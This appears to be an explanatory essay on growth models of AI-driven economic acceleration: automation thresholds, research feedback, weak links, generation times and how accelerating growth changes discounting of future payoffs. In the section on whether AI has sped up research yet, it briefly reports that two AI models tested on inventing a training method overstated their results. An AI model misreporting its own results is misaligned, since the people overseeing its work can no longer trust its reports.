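AI could restore Kremer's feedback loop if people invested extra output in machines that did human work. The size of the acceleration would depend on which work the machines took over.

### Machines that do some of the work

In the production formula Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), α can stand for the share of tasks that machines do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* adopts this reading from the economist Joseph Zeira, so automation means a rise in α. Suppose technology improves by 1%. Output rises by 1%, and if people save a constant share of it, the capital stock eventually rises by 1% too. That capital adds another α% to output, the capital bought with the extra output adds α²%, and so on. The series 1 + α + α² + … adds up to 1/(1 − α), so in the long run

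growth of output per person = g / (1 − α)

where g is the growth rate of technology. With α at a third and technology improving by 1.33% a year, output per person grows by 2%. If machines took over half the tasks that people still do, α would rise to two thirds and growth to 4%.

Trammell and Korinek apply the same formula to an economy in which machines have replaced all human labour and only natural resources are fixed. Resources currently earn less than 5% of income. With α at 95%, growth would be about 27% a year, more than ten times today's rate, but it would still be constant.

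### Machines that do all of it

If α reaches 1, the series no longer converges, and output is A × K. Each new machine adds as much output as the last, so capital can drive growth by itself. If people save a share s of output and machines never wear out, capital and output both grow at the rate s × A. Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A at 0.3 and saving at 20%, growth is 6% a year. If 5% of machines wore out every year, growth would be 1%.

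Full automation therefore allows growth to continue without new technology, but growth is fast only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI software could match the efficiency of the human brain, which they took to perform about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, an AI worker would then cost about $15,000. In their model, an economy that saved at least a fifth of its output would grow by more than 30% a year, even if technology never improved and hardware never got cheaper.

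Growth could eventually accelerate even if robots stay expensive. Trammell and Korinek point out that rising wages will at some point make robots worth building, provided they can do all human work at some finite cost. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero. Wages themselves could rise or fall, so average consumption might be a poor measure of how well off most people are.

### Better machines

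If technology also improves at a constant rate, the growth rate keeps rising but output stays finite at every date, which is called a Type I explosion. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

Trammell and Korinek show that if people respond to rapid growth by saving less, this would slow growth but could not stop it from accelerating, as long as inequality aversion, θ, stays constant. Anyone can earn a return of A by buying machines, so the real interest rate equals A, again ignoring wear. By the Ramsey rule, consumption then grows at (A − ρ)/θ. With ρ = 1% and θ = 2, an interest rate of 30% implies consumption growth of 14.5% a year, and an interest rate of 60% implies 29.5%. Better machines raise A, and therefore raise both consumption growth and the discount rate.

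### Machines that do research

So far technology has improved at a fixed pace. In most modern growth models its pace depends on how much research people do and how hard new ideas are to find:

growth rate of A = c × R × A^(−β)

where R is research input, c is a constant, and β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower progress. To keep technology growing at a constant rate, research input has to grow β times as fast as technology. For the US economy as a whole, β is about 3.

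Suppose machines do all research but people are still essential to production. Better technology raises output, some of which is spent on more machines for research, and these improve technology further. With β at 3, this loop is too weak to sustain growth by itself. According to Trammell and Korinek, it would raise the long-run growth rate of technology only from one third to one half of the population growth rate.

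The short run could be more dramatic. They calculate that if AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The combined capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might also produce the machines needed to automate everything else.

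The outcome changes completely when machines do all the work in both production and research. Ignoring wear, and letting c absorb the share of machines that do research, capital grows at the rate s × A, while technology grows at the rate c × K × A^(−β). Dividing the yearly change in K by the yearly change in A gives

dK/dA = (s/c) × A^β

and integrating gives

K = s × A^(1+β) / (c × (1 + β)) + a constant

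The constant becomes negligible as A grows. Putting this K into the equation for technology leaves

growth rate of A = s × A / (1 + β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1, so A becomes infinite at a finite date for every value of β. If ideas get harder to find, the economy needs more machines to find them, but the number of machines grows exponentially even without technological progress, and this growth always makes up for the extra difficulty.

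A larger β only postpones the date. Suppose s × A is again 6% and the constant is already negligible. If β = 1, technology initially grows by 3% a year and becomes infinite after 33 years. If β = 3.1, it initially grows by about 1.5% a year and becomes infinite after 68 years. Output grows faster than technology throughout because capital is growing too. In the slower case, output initially grows by 7.5% a year.

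### How much automation is enough?

Growth can explode even if machines do only part of the work. Suppose they do a share α of production and a share m of research. A 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the capital stock by 1/(1 − α)%. This raises research input by m/(1 − α)%, which in turn raises technology by m/((1 − α)β)%. If m/((1 − α)β) is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before, and technology becomes infinite at a finite date. When α, m and β are all one half, the value is 2, so growth would explode with half of production and half of research automated.

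*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* stated this condition in 2019, but its proof contained an error, which Trammell found and corrected. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives a shorter proof of the same condition, which he obtained from the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Depreciation does not change the condition, because a constant rate of wear hardly matters once growth is fast enough.

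Erdil and Besiroglu had applied the condition to an economy with fully automated research (m = 1). With β at 3.1 for the whole economy, they found that growth would explode if α exceeded 0.68, about twice capital's present share. They gave about even odds that widespread automation would occur and be followed by growth above 30% a year by 2100. Two years earlier, in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Tom Davidson had argued that AI could restore increasing returns to capital and technology. Assuming sufficiently advanced AI, he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%.

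### Software, hardware and everything else

A single β for all research hides large differences. Chips have improved far more per unit of research effort than the economy as a whole, and better chips directly increase the supply of AI workers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides research into three sectors: AI software (S), computer hardware (H) and general research (A), which raises productivity in the rest of the economy.

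The amount of work AI can do depends on software efficiency, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much is spent on computers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly expresses the number of AI researchers as algorithm quality times available computing power, divided by the computing power needed to run one copy. Doubling either algorithm quality or available computing power therefore doubles the number of AI researchers.

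Davidson and his co-authors find that growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over, in production (Y) or in one of the research sectors, and 1 − α is labour's share of output. The condition follows from tracing the effects of 1% more AI labour:

- In software research, AI does a share fS of the tasks, so research input rises by fS% and software eventually improves by fS/βS%.
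- In hardware research, the same steps improve chips by fH/βH%.
- In production, labour input rises by fY%. This raises output by (1 − α)fY% at first, and by fY% once people have reinvested the gains.
- In general research, technology improves by fA/βA%, and reinvestment raises the effect on output to fA/((1 − α)βA)%.

Better software and better chips increase AI labour directly. Higher output also increases it, because a richer economy can buy more computers. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, the initial increase has produced a larger one, and the process speeds up. The software and hardware effects form a technological feedback loop, in which research improves the AI that does the research. The other two effects form an economic loop, in which higher output funds more AI.

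The paper's estimates are about 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH and 3.1 for βA. With labour's share at two thirds, automating every sector equally multiplies f by 1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48, or about 7.5. The threshold is one divided by this multiplier.

| Where AI takes over tasks | Multiplier of f | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
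| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Production and general research | 1.48 | 67% |
| Software research only | 1 | more than 100% |
| Production only | 1 | more than 100% |

The last row matches the simpler models. Automating all production but nothing else brings the total to exactly 1, which gives fast but steady growth.

The thresholds are low mainly because of chips. A task automated in hardware research counts five times as much as one in production and about ten times as much as one in general research. (*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists about their paper, gives the factor of ten for production, which does not match the condition.) If βH were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 29%.

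Automation below the 13% threshold still raises growth, and does so more steeply as it approaches the threshold. This is because each round of feedback adds a fraction of what the previous round added, and the total rises steeply as that fraction approaches 1. The column puts the share needed to double long-run growth at 8%.

The 13% figure also depends on the generous assumption that more AI work in some tasks can always make up for a lack of human work in others, which rules out weak links. Davidson and his co-authors consider weak links important, though they find that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Zeira's formula uses the same assumption, and it implies that two centuries of automation should have raised both growth and capital's share of income. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* notes that both were fairly stable for most of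 the twentieth century, which is a reason to be cautious about the assumption.

### A singularity within six years

If the feedback only just crosses the threshold, output may take many decades to become infinite, as the column acknowledges. To estimate the timing, the column uses a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. In this simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

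In this scenario, software contributes 1 to the condition and the other sectors together contribute 0.32, of which hardware supplies 0.25. The total of 1.32 is comfortably above the threshold, but it depends heavily on βS. If βS is 1.5, software contributes only 0.67 and the total falls to 0.99, which is too low for an explosion.

The date is even more sensitive when software has to drive the process alone. Suppose that the stock of computers is fixed and AI does all software research. Software then grows at a rate proportional to S^(1−βS), which is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1 − βS. According to the column, the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. Efficiency has thus tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. Starting from that rate, the formula t* = 1/(ε × g0) gives these dates:

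| βS | Years until software becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 91 |
| 1 or more | never |

Existing data could not distinguish a βS of 0.9, which implies a growth explosion within a decade, from a βS of 1.1, which implies a slowdown.

If AI labour grew explosively, people's incomes would rise more slowly. If AI does 5% of production tasks and labour earns two thirds of income, output is proportional to AI labour raised to the power 0.033. AI labour would then have to grow about a billionfold to double output, before counting any reinvestment or gains from general research. Consumption, which determines the discount rate, could therefore stay close to its old path until shortly before the singularity. It would rise much earlier if AI took over more of production.

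On the other hand, the condition assumes that spending on computers grows only as fast as output, and at present it grows much faster. The column reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, and Trammell and Korinek note that information-processing equipment still takes up less than 2% of American GDP. Spending could outpace output for some years, which would speed up AI progress even if the feedback were too weak to sustain an explosion.

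### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

Economists estimate β by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of the technology. This works when the technology has improved at a steady pace, because the growing effort must then have offset the growing difficulty. The efficiency of chips has doubled about every 18 months, while the research workforce behind them has grown a fifth as fast, so β is about 0.2. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown about three times as fast as productivity, so β is about 3. Both estimates come from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

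A β estimated in this way combines two possible effects. Ideas may get harder to find, and researchers may duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The data do not separate these effects. The explosion threshold depends only on the combined figure, but the speed of an explosion depends on the size of each effect.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates of r for software, where r is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Since r = 1/β, progress accelerates by itself when r is above 1.

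| Technology | r | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Image recognition (training efficiency) | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips | 5 | 0.2 |

Most of the software figures measure only how much less computing a program needs to do the same job. Better software can also do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. One estimate that accounts for both effects is an r of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The corresponding range for βS, from 2.5 down to 0.28, includes both a rapid explosion and no explosion.

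Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate a chance of about 50% that software progress would accelerate by itself once AI did all the research. They put the chance at 65% for chip design and 80% for chip production, in which robots would build the factories. With all three feedback loops working together, the chance rises to 90%. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

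The chip estimate assumes that chipmakers gained nothing from advances in other industries, as Trammell and Korinek point out. If they did gain, the estimate overstates what their own research achieved, and βH is higher than 0.2. Chips are also approaching physical limits, at which β would rise. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make several adjustments in both directions and get an r of about 4, which would raise the threshold for automation everywhere from 13% to 15%.

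Past values of β may not apply to AI researchers. As more people went into research, their average ability probably fell, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that correcting for this lowers β for the whole economy from about 3 to 1.7. AI would not have this problem, because a laboratory could run many copies of its best model. AI might also absorb far more existing knowledge than any person can. But if the easiest discoveries are already gone, better researchers still face the harder ones that remain, which *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* compares to improving the fishermen without changing "what is in the pond".

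The most serious challenge to a βS of 1 concerns computing power. AI laboratories have run more experiments as well as hired more staff, so researchers account for only part of past progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates of about 1.1 for software, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing 1.1 by 0.85 gives an r of 1.3, which suggests acceleration. But if computing power accounts for two thirds of research input, total input has grown at 1.15 and r is 0.96. More AI researchers would increase only the remaining third, so with a fixed stock of computers the effective r is about 0.3.

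That corresponds to a βS of about 3. In the six-year scenario, the total would then be about 0.64 instead of 1.32, and growth would not explode. The growth rates are also uncertain, because laboratories benefit from outside research that the input figures omit, and software may not have improved at a steady pace. The article therefore proposes measuring the effect directly, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

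## What could keep AI-driven growth from exploding?

Scarce computing power could hold back AI research no matter how many AI researchers there were. Essential tasks that improve slowly, known as weak links, could hold back the wider economy in the same way. The time each round of AI improvement takes could also slow growth, as could physical limits on energy, land and materials. Weak links could keep growth close to its present rate for decades, whereas these last two constraints mostly take effect once growth is already very fast.

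### Why infinite software would raise output by only 2%

A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but as Jones points out, its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

How much such tasks hold back output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. The production formula A × K^α × L^(1−α) sets σ to 1, so output becomes infinite if even one task becomes infinitely productive. When σ is below 1, output stays finite unless every task improves without limit.

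Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model in which σ is below 1. The arithmetic is simplest when σ is 0.5. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If S is the quantity of software and X the quantity of everything else, both starting at 1, then output Y follows

1/Y = 0.02/S + 0.98/X

If software becomes unlimited, the first term vanishes. 1/Y falls from 1 to 0.98, so output rises by 2%. More generally, if tasks that earn a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

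(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which reduces the gain from infinite software to 0.9%. The gain is still small if σ is 0.5 or 0.75. The value of σ matters much more when they suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output then rises by 19% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than threefold if σ is 0.75.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar example from Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result when σ is 0.2.

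These calculations include only the tasks that software or cognitive workers already do. AI could also take over other tasks and speed up research, and estimating those effects requires a model of how automation changes over time.

### Machines and workers since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, firms give each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Automating a task hardly changes output at first, because firms switch when the two costs are equal. Output rises afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do.

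To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each was at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Official data on output, capital and labour imply that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower, because existing machines would have kept improving only at tasks that no longer limited output.

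Independent evidence supports the choice of σ. Most of the cited estimates for how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and σ should be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks. Computers also earn a smaller share of national income than they did in 2000, even though there is far more computing power. A σ below 1 would produce this, because as an input becomes more plentiful, its price falls enough to outweigh the growth in its quantity.

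The measure of automation is less reliable. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 points to 0.1. In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

### Growth paths to 2060

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which higher output funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. One scenario extends the historical trend in American private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where machine productivity has grown at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. The projections changed during 2026, and the latest figures come from slides Jones presented in May.

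| Version | Historical pace: income above steady 2% trend, 2040 | Same, 2060 | Computer-industry pace: growth in 2030 | Same, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | – | – |
| March | 3% | 13% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| May | 4% | 15% | 7.3% | 13.0% |

At the historical pace, annual growth in the March version reaches only 2.5% by 2075, although it would eventually approach 19%. The feedback in that version is about 95% as strong as an explosion would require. In the January version, the feedback was strong enough for an explosion, yet income in 2060 was only slightly higher than in the March version. Whether the modeled economy eventually explodes therefore makes little difference to people's incomes over the next few decades.

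If machines everywhere improve at the computer industry's pace, the feedback is about twice as strong as the threshold. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth still accelerates at first but eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. The explosive path starts in 2020 and takes about 40 years even with such strong feedback. Its initial growth rate is 4.2%, about twice the long-run American rate, so its dates are best read as years since machines everywhere began improving that quickly.

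### How fast could machines replace the weak links?

When capital's share of income is stable, output per person in this model grows at roughly

0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate

where the automation rate is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The factor of 1.43 is 1/(1−σ) with σ at 0.3. It is above 1 because automation lets workers concentrate on the tasks that still hold output back. By this formula, growth of 30% a year requires an automation rate of about 21%, twelve times the historical one. The number of tasks left to people would halve every three years or so.

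Growth could thus be very fast despite weak links if automation was fast too. Davidson and his co-authors reached the same conclusion in their work on explosive growth. Most of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is about the pace.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the grounds that general-purpose robots will match human workers by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can learn many tasks, which is a good reason not to rely on the old rate of automation. But the forecast also assumes that AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests will carry over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a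 confused night.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would direct research towards the tasks that held them back. The model also does not separate AI research from other research, so it cannot represent AI that improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers would grow with investment. All of these changes would probably speed up growth, but, as Coey acknowledges, nobody can say by how much until someone builds the model.

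Some weak links may survive because customers prefer to be served by people. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas in Washington, DC, who earned over $17 an hour even though machines could already pour coffee. As people get richer, they may spend a growing share of their income on such services, which would slow the growth of measured GDP. This shift would not slow the production of robots by other robots, which doesn't depend on those services.

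### Each round of improvement takes time

A growth equation such as dA/dt = A² assumes that every gain in AI capability, A, immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new system before it can use that system for research. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, and proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when two conditions hold:

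- The generation times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, A is finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount. If the second fails, A never rises above some finite level, however many rounds there are.

Ord illustrates the theorem with an example from Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so computers become infinitely fast after four years.

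A can become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shorten fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit. A then stays finite at every date, even if each round multiplies it by an enormous number. If the nth round instead takes 1/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.6 years, and A becomes infinite even if each round adds only one unit.

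Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking method could take decades, and improving the main training run of an AI model takes months. An AI agent can revise the software around it in seconds, but these improvements probably run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Ord also shows that, even if improvements arrive continuously, any fixed delay between a gain and its effect on further research prevents growth from becoming infinite in finite time.

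A minimum generation time still allows extreme growth. If rounds in Solomonoff's example cannot be shorter than a month, the first five take a little under four years and make computers 32 times faster. After that, speed doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year. With a minimum of one year, speed would only double annually. The minimum round length therefore matters far more in practice than whether A becomes infinite.

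Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. While people do the research, AI capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over, rounds of improvement get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, provided that each round still improves A by about the same percentage. Finally, A approaches an upper limit and levels off. The hyperbolic equation might describe the second phase well, even though it would be wrong about how that phase ends.

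### What physical limits would cap

Physical limits could cap the level of output, its yearly increase, or its percentage growth rate, with very different consequences. On the earlier hyperbolic path, growth starts at 2% and output reaches infinity after 50 years. Growth reaches 30% shortly before year 47, when output is 15 times its starting level. The values below assume that a limit takes effect abruptly at that moment.

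| Limit on | Output in year 50 | Output in year 60 | Growth rate in year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of output | 15 | 15 | 0% |
| Yearly increase | 30 | 75 | 6% |
| Growth rate | 41 | 819 | 30% |

All three paths are identical for almost 47 years, so none of these limits prevents the acceleration.

Ord's examples of a ceiling on AI capability include the best possible chips, the information available for training and the energy of a single star. An explosion could stop far below the limits of intelligence if it hit the limits of one kind of chip or algorithm.

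If each round of AI improvement takes some minimum time, that limits the growth rate when each round improves AI by a constant percentage, and the yearly increase when each round adds a constant amount. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the economist Thomas Philippon as saying that American productivity has grown by a roughly constant amount each year for the past 130 years, with one break around 1930. If he is right, AI might raise that yearly amount, after which percentage growth would slowly decline again as productivity rose.

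Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments from physical limits rarely specify how much acceleration the limits would allow. The weak-link formula provides one estimate. Suppose natural resources earn 5% of income and everything else becomes unlimited. Output then has no ceiling if σ is 1, but rises only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. Ordinary exponential growth at the starting rate of 2% would reach that level in about 64 years.

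The 3.6-fold ceiling assumes no improvement in resource efficiency. Doubling the output from each tonne of metal or unit of energy would double the ceiling. Resource limits could stop an acceleration early if substitution is difficult and efficiency improves slowly. A small resource share does not by itself show that these limits are far away.

### Has AI sped up research yet?

Weak links are the constraint most likely to be slowing growth already, and AI laboratories should be among the first places where automation overcomes them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If βS is 1, even fully automating 26%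 of all software research would contribute only about 0.26 to the total of 1 that an explosion requires.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the lab's AI progress. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Weak links would produce this pattern. If coding were half of all research work and AI made it free and instant, research output would rise by only about 35% under the weak-link formula with σ = 0.3.

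But in an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The October report is better evidence for the period it covers because it relied on a measured trend, but the trend may have changed since then.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI tested a less routine part of the work by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. This was only one task, but it suggests that inventing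 new methods was still a weak link for those models, even though they were already capable programmers.

In a paper first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, William Nordhaus used national statistics to test whether computing was driving the economy towards a singularity. This would require information to substitute easily for other inputs, with σ above 1. Productivity growth would then accelerate, capital would earn a rising share of income, and computers would make up a growing part of that capital. Most of his tests were negative, and he calculated that even the indicators moving in the predicted direction would need about a century to reach the necessary levels.

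Since then, the indicators have moved in different directions. American productivity growth has picked up since mid-2022. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, but most of that rise came before generative AI could have had much effect. At that pace, the share would take roughly another 150 years to reach 100%. Computers' share of income fell over the same period, from about 4.3% to 3.0%, although the data end before most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

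## What is a fixed payoff in the distant future worth if growth accelerates?

If none of these constraints slows growth for several decades and consumption per person follows the hyperbolic path, a fixed payoff, whose size does not depend on the economy's performance, loses value. How much it loses depends mainly on when it arrives.

### The discount factor on a hyperbolic path

On the hyperbolic path, c(T)/c(0) equals (1 − T/t*)^(−1/ε). Putting this into the Ramsey discount factor, e^(−ρT) × (c(T)/c(0))^(−θ), gives the value today of a certain payoff of 1 at date T:

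D(T) = e^(−ρT) × (1 − T/t*)^(θ/ε)

The first factor comes from pure time preference and is the same as under steady growth. The second factor falls from 1 today to zero at t* for any positive θ and ε.

The Ramsey rule still holds at each moment, but the growth rate in it is now 1/(ε × (t* − T)), so the discount rate at date T is

r(T) = ρ + θ / (ε × (t* − T))

This rate rises without limit as t* approaches. The table uses the earlier 50-year example, in which growth starts at 2% and ε = 1, with ρ at 1% and θ at 2.

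| Years until payoff | Discount rate at that date | Value today, steady 2% growth | Value today, hyperbolic growth | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 0.607 | 0.579 | 95% |
| 25 | 9% | 0.287 | 0.195 | 68% |
| 40 | 21% | 0.135 | 0.027 | 20% |
| 45 | 41% | 0.105 | 0.006 | 6% |
| 49 | 201% | 0.086 | 0.0002 | 0.3% |

On the hyperbolic path, a payoff keeps more than half its steady-growth value if it arrives before about year 31. After that, the loss grows quickly. A project that costs 0.1 today and pays 1 in 40 years is worth doing under steady growth, but on the hyperbolic path it would have to pay nearly 4 to justify the same cost.

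The annual discount rate on the 40-year payoff reaches 21% by the end but averages only 9% over the whole period, because growth is close to normal for the first two decades. A 40-year bond yield would reflect the average.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies the Ramsey rule to growth of 30% a year. With θ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the real interest rate would be 31%, which the paper calls unprecedentedly high. On the 50-year path with θ = 2, the discount rate is 61% when growth reaches 30%.

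### Only the level of consumption at the payoff date matters

The Ramsey discount factor depends on consumption only through its levels today and at date T. If people consume five times as much in year 40 as they do now, a payoff of 1 in that year is worth 0.027 today. The value is the same whether consumption followed the hyperbolic path, grew at a steady 4% a year, or stayed flat for 39 years and then jumped.

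The growth path does affect the value of payoffs at other dates. In year 25, people would consume 2.7 times as much as today under steady 4% growth, but only twice as much on the hyperbolic path. A payoff in that year would therefore be worth 0.104 under steady growth and 0.195 on the hyperbolic path.

An explosion in AI capability therefore lowers the value of a fixed payoff only if it raises consumption before the payoff arrives. If AI improved hyperbolically but weak links held consumption growth to 2% until year 49, the 40-year payoff would still be worth 0.135.

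### A payment that continues forever

A perpetuity, which pays 1 a year forever, loses a much smaller share of its value than a single distant payoff does when growth accelerates. Its value is the sum of the discount factors at all dates. Under steady growth, this is 1/0.05, or 20. On the hyperbolic path, payments after year 50 are worth nothing, but the perpetuity is still worth about 14.8.

| Payments made in | Steady 2% growth | Hyperbolic growth |
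|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 20 | 12.64 | 12.04 |
| Years 20 to 50 | 5.72 | 2.74 |
| After year 50 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Total | 20.00 | 14.78 |

Nearly two thirds of the perpetuity's value comes from its first 20 years, when the two paths hardly differ. The singularity eliminates the value of every payment after year 50, but those payments would have made up only 8% of the total at a discount rate of 5%.

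### How the result depends on θ and ε

Chow et al. report that economists usually choose values equivalent to a θ between 0.5 and 5. The next table covers that range for the same growth paths.

| θ | 40-year payoff, steady | 40-year payoff, hyperbolic | Perpetuity, steady | Perpetuity, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.300 | 50.0 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.134 | 33.3 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 20.0 | 14.8 |
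| 5 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 9.1 | 7.8 |

A higher θ makes a single payoff in year 40 more sensitive to acceleration. The payoff loses a third of its value when θ is 0.5 and 98% when θ is 5. With the θ of 1.25 that Freeman and Groom recommend for Britain, its value falls from 0.247 to 0.090. The perpetuity becomes less sensitive as θ rises, losing 45% of its value at the lowest θ and only 14% at the highest. A high θ discounts later payments heavily even under steady growth, so discounting them further has little effect on the total.

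The feedback exponent ε affects both when the singularity occurs and how suddenly value disappears. All the paths below start at 2% growth, with θ set back to 2.

| ε | t* (years) | Payoff in 20 years | Payoff in 40 years | Perpetuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (steady growth) | never | 0.368 | 0.135 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.362 | 0.126 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.335 | 0.087 | 17.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.295 | 0.027 | 14.8 |
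| 2 | 25 | 0.164 | 0 | 11.5 |

If ε is 0.1, an investor could ignore the acceleration for any ordinary project. If ε is 2, people one year before the singularity are only five times as rich as today, so a payoff arriving at that point is still worth 0.03, more than a hundred times as much as the corresponding payoff when ε is 1.

### Hyperbolic growth is the opposite of hyperbolic discounting

Economists and psychologists use "hyperbolic discounting" for something quite different, namely discount rates that *fall* as the delay gets longer. Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, show how such rates can arise when people disagree. Suppose that each person discounts at a constant rate, and that these rates follow an exponential distribution with mean L. The average discount factor at time t is then

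1 / (1 + L × t)

At long delays, only people with low discount rates give the future much weight, so they dominate the average. If L is 5%, a payoff in 40 years is worth 0.333, and the discount rate at that date has fallen to 1.7%. The same payoff is worth 0.135 under steady growth, which also starts at 5%, and 0.027 under the hyperbolic growth path.

The two ideas are easy to confuse because they are mathematically close. Brody and Hughston also use the more general form (1 + Lt/λ)^(−λ), with λ positive. Setting λ to −θ/ε and L to θ times the initial growth rate turns this into the factor (1 − T/t*)^(θ/ε). Changing the sign of λ makes the discount rate rise instead of fall.

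*Planetary boundaries of consumption growth* (2018) argues that growth in consumption per person must eventually decline, and that long-term discount rates should decline with it.

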